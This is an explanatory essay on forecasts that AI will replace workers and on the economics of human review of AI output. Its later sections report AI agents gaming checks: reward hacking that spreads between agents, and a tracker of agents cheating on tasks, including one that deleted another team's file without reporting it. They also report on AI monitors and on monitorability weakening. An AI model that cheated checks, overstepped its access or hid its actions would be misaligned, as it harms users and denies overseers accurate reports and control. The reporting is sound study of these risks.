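Frey and Osborne also covered nearly the whole economy, with scores for 702 occupations, but they began with a hand-picked group of 70. Together with machine learning researchers, they judged whether computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks in each of the 70, assuming enough data was available, and rated 37 as fully automatable. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted these judgements from nine job characteristics, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to score every occupation. Occupations with an automation probability of at least 0.7 counted as high risk, and these employed 47 per cent of US workers.

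The model reproduced the judgements well. When Frey and Osborne fitted it to half of the 70 occupations and tested it on the rest, it ranked an occupation labelled automatable above one labelled non-automatable about 89 per cent of the time. But this test compares the model with the researchers' opinions, so it can't show whether those opinions were right.

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, doubt several of the labels, such as the one for accountants and auditors, whose tasks include interviewing staff and interpreting accounts. They also object to the assumption about data, because collecting information is an important part of many skilled jobs. For example, an auditor who has to find out whether stock exists cannot start with a complete record of it.

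Frey and Osborne called 47 per cent of jobs potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", but did not forecast that those jobs would disappear. They did not estimate how many employers would automate, and they left out wages, the cost of machines, regulation and growth in demand. But they also wrote that computers were likely to replace high-probability occupations "relatively soon", which made it easier to read the figure as a forecast. *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from the Washington think tank ITIF, treats the study as an estimate that technology would probably eliminate 47 per cent of jobs within 20 years.

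The table compares some of the scores with changes in employment. The periods differ, so only the direction of change is comparable.

| Occupation | Probability of automation | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 0.98 | −43%, 2010–25 |
| Telephone operators | 0.97 | −17%, 2019–24 |
| Accountants and auditors | 0.94 | about +5% projected by 2034 |
| Medical transcriptionists | 0.89 | −27%, 2016–25 |
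| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | +8%, 2016–25 |

The scores match these cases well, with auditors as the main exception, but they do less well in wider checks. An article in IndustryWeek found that occupations with higher scores were only slightly more likely to have lost jobs. Coelli and Borland found that, for job changes between 2013 and 2018, the scores added nothing to an older method that simply classifies occupations by whether their work is routine and whether it is manual.

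Broady and colleagues compared the scores with employment changes between 2019 and 2024 in 70 occupations. On average, employment fell by 3 per cent in high-risk occupations and 6 per cent in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8 per cent in low-risk ones. These averages weight all occupations equally, regardless of size. Employment of fashion models, whom Frey and Osborne had rated at 0.98, rose by 131 per cent. Without them, average employment in the high-risk group would also have fallen by about 6 per cent.

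The 70 occupations in this check came from lists of those most and least suited to AI, so they are not a random sample. The period also includes the pandemic, and Broady and colleagues do not claim that automation caused the changes. Together, the checks suggest that the scores help somewhat in predicting which occupations will shrink but very little in predicting by how much.

Other researchers estimated a much lower risk. The New Statesman reports that the OECD in 2018 put 10 per cent of US jobs and 12 per cent of British ones at high risk. Seven years after the original study, Frey told the magazine it was still "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

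### Errors about capability and errors about employment

A forecast that AI will replace workers combines two predictions, one about what AI will be able to do and one about how employers will respond, and either can be wrong when the other is right. Bessen (2015) wrote in *Tellers, toil and technology* that computers could already diagnose breast cancer from X-rays at least as well as the average radiologist, but he expected technology mostly to move workers into new jobs. A year later, Hinton started from a similar view of what AI could do and concluded that medical schools should stop training radiologists.

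Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake and underestimated what AI would be able to do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

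Some forecasters greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Todd expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September. The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that solved one of the seven.

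Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, but they underestimated how much AI would improve. A given improvement in AI may affect employment less than they assumed, or the effect may take longer to appear. The evidence so far fits both explanations, but the second implies larger job losses later.

The effect has been small partly because AI use is limited. AI assisted with 5.7 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, compared with the 4 per cent most forecasters expected. If those tasks took as long as other tasks and AI halved the time, it would save less than 3 per cent of working time.

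*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a scorecard on the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five forecasts by August 2026 and marked four as missed. The misses include the forecasts that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would write 90 per cent of code. The site deliberately chooses the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

The website's scorecard also counts a forecast as missed if the event comes too late. Todd, who treats a year's delay as a small error, finds that what company leaders said would happen in six months has tended to happen in six to 18 months. Todd's scoring is more useful to a worker deciding whether to retrain.

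### How the verdict changes with the year

Forecasts about jobs can look wrong for decades and then look much better, or the reverse.

| Forecast | Scored earlier | Scored later |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 75% of tellers replaced (1973) | 2010: twice as many as in 1970 | 2025: 43% fewer than in 2010, but still more than in 1970 |
| 70–80% fewer operators in large cities (1917) | Mid-century: nearly twice as many nationally as in 1920 | 1984: 78% fewer nationally than in 1920 |
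| 18% more interpreters and translators, 2016–26 | 2023: slightly ahead of schedule | 2025: less than half the projected gain |

The operator forecast matches the 1984 figure partly by luck, because AT&T's engineers were estimating how many operators large cities would need, not national employment. In smaller cities that switched to dialling, the number of young operators immediately fell by a similar proportion. The forecast could therefore look right in one city even when national statistics seemed to contradict it.

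Corrections can go out of date as quickly as forecasts. In March 2015, Conversable Economist corrected Obama for using cash machines as an example of lost jobs. The correction was true of the previous four decades, but the number of bank tellers was already falling when it was published.

Whether translators count as a case of growth or decline also depends on the data used. The official count that includes self-employed translators and interpreters rose by 8 per cent between 2016 and 2025. Broady and colleagues used a survey of employers, which leaves out the self-employed, and found a fall of 9 per cent between 2019 and 2024.

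The score given to a forecast of AI progress can change within months. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very rapid progress towards superintelligence. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put measurable progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By July, with more data, their preliminary figure was 75 per cent. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75 per cent in February, though they considered that a worse measure.

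Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" runs until 2033, so it is too early for a final verdict on their estimate. They put most office and administrative workers at risk. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that this group will lose about 762,000 jobs, or 3.9 per cent of its total, between 2024 and 2034.

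## Forecasts that AI will replace the people who check AI

Some forecasters expect AI to check its own output, which would leave human reviewers with little to do. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human checking will instead become the main limit on economic growth. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The economists expect AI to make answers so cheap to produce that most of the difficulty will be in checking whether they are right.

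### The cost of automating and the cost of checking

Their model arranges tasks on a scale from 0 to 1, from the easiest to automate to the hardest. For a task at position i, the two costs are:

- cost of automating = i ÷ K
- cost of checking = w × t ÷ S

K is computing power multiplied by the knowledge that AI can draw on, w is the reviewer's wage and S is the reviewer's experience. The feedback time, t, is how long it takes to find out whether the result was right. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, but an investor in a start-up may wait years. The wait counts as a cost because somebody is liable for an error until it is discovered. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often recognise a bad result without waiting.

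If K rises tenfold, automating any task costs 90 per cent less. But checking becomes cheaper only if reviewers gain experience, accept lower pay or learn of results sooner. An employer automates a task when automation costs less than the wage, and can afford to check the result when checking costs less than the budget for it. These two conditions divide work into four kinds, shown here with examples.

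| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: matching invoices with payments | Runaway risk zone: writing a ten-year business strategy |
| Expensive to automate | Artisan zone: repairing an old roof | Pure tacit zone: choosing which founders to back before they have a product |

As computing power grows, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. If reviewers also lose experience, tasks move from left to right, so more work ends up in the runaway risk zone, where employers can afford to automate it but not to check it.

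Catalini and colleagues did not fit their model to data. They take wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given, so the model can't show when checking will become the limit or how many reviewers will have jobs. Their conclusion also depends on two definitions. They count output as productive only if people can afford to check it, so unchecked output adds nothing to production even when it is correct. Once a machine can perform a check, such as running a code test, they reclassify that check as ordinary work that AI can do. Human checking therefore stays scarce partly by definition, no matter how many checks machines take over.

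### Why reviewers can be scarce while more work goes unchecked

In the model, a shortage of expert reviewers raises their pay, and higher pay makes employers check less, so the shortage may not help people who want to become reviewers. Suppose a reviewer with 5 units of experience earns $50 an hour and a result takes 10 hours to become clear. By the formula, the check costs $100. A reviewer with twice the experience and the same wage could do it for $50. But if doubling the experience triples the wage, the check costs $150, and an employer with a budget of $80 skips it.

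Catalini and colleagues therefore expect employers to hire expert reviewers where failure would cost the employer a lot, as in healthcare, finance and defence. Elsewhere, they expect companies to use AI's output without expert checks. Even companies that hire experts will have to check only a sample of AI's output, because that output can grow much faster than the number of experts.

The need for review can differ from paid demand for it. The claim that human checking will limit growth is about need, but people can easily mistake it for a forecast of more jobs. The model is compatible with a small, well-paid group of reviewers and a large amount of work that nobody examines. Software companies may already be moving in this direction, since they are merging more code without review.

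### Whether AI can do the checking

The main objection to the model is that AI also makes checking cheaper. Catalini and colleagues include this possibility in an extension where each check is done by a human or a machine, whichever costs less, and the machine's cost falls as computing power grows. With enough computing power, machines could check everything within budget.

Catalini and colleagues consider this an illusion because an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI it checks. Suppose AI produces 1,000 items, 50 of them wrong. A checker that catches 90 per cent of errors leaves 5. But if 30 of the errors come from a blind spot the checker shares, it misses all 30, plus 2 of the other 20, and leaves 32. The company would believe its error rate was 0.5 per cent when it was 3.2 per cent.

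The size of this problem is an empirical question. Catalini and colleagues model it as a penalty, which they assume is large but don't estimate. Companies can reduce the overlap by using a checker from another developer or by adding tests that don't depend on a model's judgement. Human reviewers don't always provide an independent check either. The mammogram readers, for example, relied on the absence of prompts. Catalini and colleagues also accept that AI can safely do work that is much easier to check than to produce, such as finding mathematical proofs. The reply is therefore strongest for work with a mechanical test of success and weakest for work like business strategy, where nobody knows the right answer for years.

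When many AI agents work together, catching one agent's error may also fail to stop others from copying it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. The experiments used 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94 per cent of them cheated too. When the label showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

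The AI reviewer in this experiment correctly rejected the bad work, but rejection was not enough because other agents could still see that work. The result is therefore not evidence that AI is bad at checking. A company could respond by deleting rejected work from the shared record, which requires no extra reviewers. But the spread of cheating does weaken the case for checking only an occasional sample, because the error rate can rise sharply between samples if agents copy each other.

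Researchers are also looking for ways to detect cheating without relying on human or AI judgement. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) notes that detection usually depends on human inspection or AI judges, both of which can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in test tasks so that a program can tell when an agent uses one. This works for measuring how a model behaves in tests, but a real task may contain loopholes that nobody planted.

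### How much checking AI agents need

Two sets of results from December 2026 are relevant to the need for review. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

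The cheating rate ranged from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table shows what these rates would mean for a company that wants no more than 1 per cent of its finished work to contain a cheat, assuming that people check a random share of the work and correct every cheat in that share.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Share people must check |
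|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | none |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 88% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 98% |

A company could thus remove nearly all of this need for review by switching models, but with a stricter limit of 0.1 per cent, people would have to check 88 per cent of GPT-6.2 Astra's work. Cheating rates in everyday use may differ from those in Gray Swan's scenarios, and these figures exclude agents' honest mistakes. But the share of AI's output that needs review varies so widely that it is hard to defend any forecast that treats it as fixed.

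Companies now commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions, its written reasoning or both. A model is "monitorable" to the extent that such checks can catch it doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

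If AI monitors catch less, people have to check more to maintain the same standard. But people who read the same actions and reasoning face some of the same difficulties, so each check may also take longer or find less. A company might hire more reviewers, or it might restrict what its agents can do. Taylor and colleagues' finding is therefore good evidence that the need for oversight is growing, but much weaker evidence that employers will pay people to provide it.

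People already have a smaller role in this kind of monitoring than in ordinary review. For its Frontier AI Trends Report, AISI used an AI monitor to search complete records of models' reasoning and actions for cheating. Staff tested the monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how many cases it missed. As in content moderation, the amount of testing need not grow with the number of records.

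### Liability and customers

An employer has a financial reason to pay for a check when it costs less than the losses it saves the employer. Suppose 1 per cent of items contain an error that does $1,000 of harm, and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors. Each check then prevents an average of $8 of harm. If a check takes six minutes of a reviewer's time at $50 an hour, it costs $5. But the employer gains only if it would bear more than 62.5 per cent of the harm. If customers or strangers would bear half, the employer spends $5 to save $4.

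Stricter liability could therefore create review work without any change in the technology, though better technology could remove that work. If the error rate falls to 0.5 per cent, each check prevents only $4 of harm, and even an employer liable for all of that harm would stop paying for the checks.

Catalini and colleagues add that each company has too little reason to invest in checking because others benefit from the tools and knowledge that checking produces. They recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance, and expect AI companies to start selling results with a guarantee. A company with enough capital could then cover some losses instead of preventing them. It would hire reviewers only if they reduced its payouts by more than they cost.

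Customers can also create paid demand for human checkers by insisting on a human check, but only if they can tell whether they got one. If checked and unchecked work look the same, sellers that skip the check can charge less and drive out the others. A signed record of who checked the work would help, although it would not show how carefully that person checked.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and education. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them in use can understand their limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on them too much, override their decisions and stop them.

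This duty was due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed it. According to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, the rules for high-risk systems now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm every match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for the police and border authorities. For other high-risk systems, Article 14 sets no minimum number of overseers and doesn't require a person to examine every decision.

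An employer probably could not meet the duty of effective oversight by having someone approve everything without the time, training or authority to disagree. But it might meet it by having a few trained people watch for unusual patterns and examine the exceptions. The maker of the breast screening software that can clear mammograms on its own already presents its monitoring system as a form of human oversight. Regulators and courts will have to decide how much checking is enough once the duty applies.

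Like Medicare's rule for radiologists, a requirement that a person approve every decision would not guarantee much work. If the number of decisions rose tenfold and the time a person spent approving each one fell from six minutes to 20 seconds, total hours would fall by 44 per cent.

### Annual audits in Illinois

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced AI models to hire an independent third party every year to audit whether they comply. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Skadden's article *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

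Laws in California and New York already require such developers to disclose how they manage risks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) stresses that Illinois goes further by requiring independent verification instead of relying on developers' own reports. This makes nominal sign-off harder, but not impossible. The developer hires its own auditor, as listed companies do, and an auditor may be reluctant to criticise a client it wants to keep. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so people who think an audit was careless can't sue under it.

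The audits will probably create few jobs. If the law covers ten companies and each annual audit takes 10,000 hours, the total is 100,000 hours a year, or about 60 full-time jobs. Audits that took ten times as long would still create only about 600. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created far more work because it applied to thousands of listed companies. Developers may also hire staff to prepare for the audits, and other states could copy the law, but the amount of work will depend mainly on how many developers such laws cover. The number of audits will not increase with the output of the developers' models.

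The law could affect the supply of qualified reviewers more than the number employed. MultiState points out that the delay until 2028 gives people time to develop expertise in auditing AI, which few have today.

### Training the next reviewers

Reviewers usually learn to recognise bad work by doing the same kind of work themselves. Catalini and colleagues call the loss of this training the "missing junior loop" and describe it with a simple equation:

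yearly change in experience = routine work + simulated practice − d × experience

Routine work and simulated practice are measured as shares of a person's working time, and d is the share of experience that goes out of date each year. Suppose people spend half their time on routine work, do no simulated practice and lose 10 per cent of their experience a year. Their experience settles at 5 units, where the yearly gain of 0.5 equals the yearly loss. If AI cuts routine work to a tenth of their time, experience falls slowly, to about 3.4 units after five years, 2.5 after ten and eventually 1. After ten years, the same check costs twice as much as it did originally, at the same wage.

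An employer that stops hiring juniors may not notice a shortage of reviewers for years. Each employer also has a reason to let others train juniors, since a trained reviewer can leave for a competitor.

As evidence that the loss has begun, Catalini and colleagues cite the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate work, and held steady or grew where they mostly use it to support their own judgement. Catalini and colleagues also cite a 2019 study of robotic surgery by Matthew Beane, in which trainee surgeons got less practice and had to learn essential skills unofficially. Neither study measured whether people became worse at checking AI's work.

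Simulated practice could replace some of the lost training. In the example, spending 40 per cent of working time on it would keep experience at 5 units, but somebody would have to pay for two days a week that produce nothing to sell. AI could make the practice more efficient by generating cases to suit each trainee. But Catalini and colleagues point out that if a simulation reproduces a task perfectly, AI can learn the task from it too. Simulated practice may therefore work best for the kinds of checking where people are least needed.

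Experienced reviewers can also end up training the AI that replaces them, as Facebook's moderators did. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse".

These effects could cause a shortage of reviewers, but only if supply falls faster than demand. If half of an employer's reviewers retire over the next ten years, and by then it needs 60 per cent fewer than it has now, it will have too many even if it trains nobody.

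### A forecast of review hours

The identity for hours of review shows how much a forecast depends on the share of items that people check. Suppose a company handles 100,000 items a month and its reviewers check every one, spending six minutes on each, for a total of 10,000 hours. AI then raises the volume to a million items a month, and better tools cut the time per item by a quarter, to 4.5 minutes.

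If the company sends 20 per cent of the items to people, they work 15,000 hours, an increase of 50 per cent. If it sends 5 per cent, they work 3,750 hours, a fall of 62.5 per cent. Hours stay the same if it sends about 13 per cent. Two forecasters who agree about the growth of AI output and the speed of reviewers could therefore still disagree about whether review work will grow, because they expect different shares of the items to go to people.

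The table shows the change in hours for other combinations, with the same cut in time per item.

| Growth in volume | 50% sent to people | 20% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | +13% | −55% | −89% | −98% |
| Tenfold | +275% | +50% | −62.5% | −92.5% |
| Thirtyfold | +1,025% | +350% | +13% | −78% |

The three terms also affect each other. If people see only the most difficult 5 per cent of items, the time per item may rise instead of falling. In the tenfold case, hours would stay level if each of these items took 12 minutes, twice the previous average. A forecaster who expects AI to take over the easy cases should therefore not also assume that the rest will be quick.

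The share of output that people review can also depend on volume. A company that only wants to measure its error rate can keep its sample the same size as volume grows, so the extra output creates no review work. Review hours grow in proportion to volume only if a law, a customer or the company's own standard keeps the share fixed.

### What a forecast must state

Many forecasts about reviewing AI are too vague to disprove. Catalini and colleagues, for instance, wrote in February 2026 that AI would transform the global economy over the next 12 to 24 months, but did not say what would count as a transformation. Their central claim, that the cost of doing work falls faster than the cost of checking it, would be easier to test. A company could record each year what it costs to write and to check comparable changes to its software.

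A checkable forecast about review jobs needs to state:

1. the kind of review work, the country and the employers it covers
2. whether it concerns the need for review or paid demand
3. the measure, such as hours, pay or number of workers, and who will publish the figures
4. the starting value and the date on which to judge the result
5. the expected volume, share sent to people and time per item
6. who will pay for the checks, and which laws or contracts will oblige them to
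7. a probability, and a result that would count against the forecast

The forecast "AI oversight will create many jobs" meets none of these conditions. A better forecast might give a 70 per cent probability that the number of moderators reported by the five largest social media platforms in the European Union will fall by at least half between 2026 and 2030. It could assume that the volume of posts will double, the share sent to people will fall by three-quarters, the time per item will stay the same, and EU law will still require people to take part in decisions on complaints. If the number of moderators halved because the platforms had relaxed their rules, the forecast would be right about jobs, but readers could compare its assumptions with what happened and see that it was wrong about the cause.
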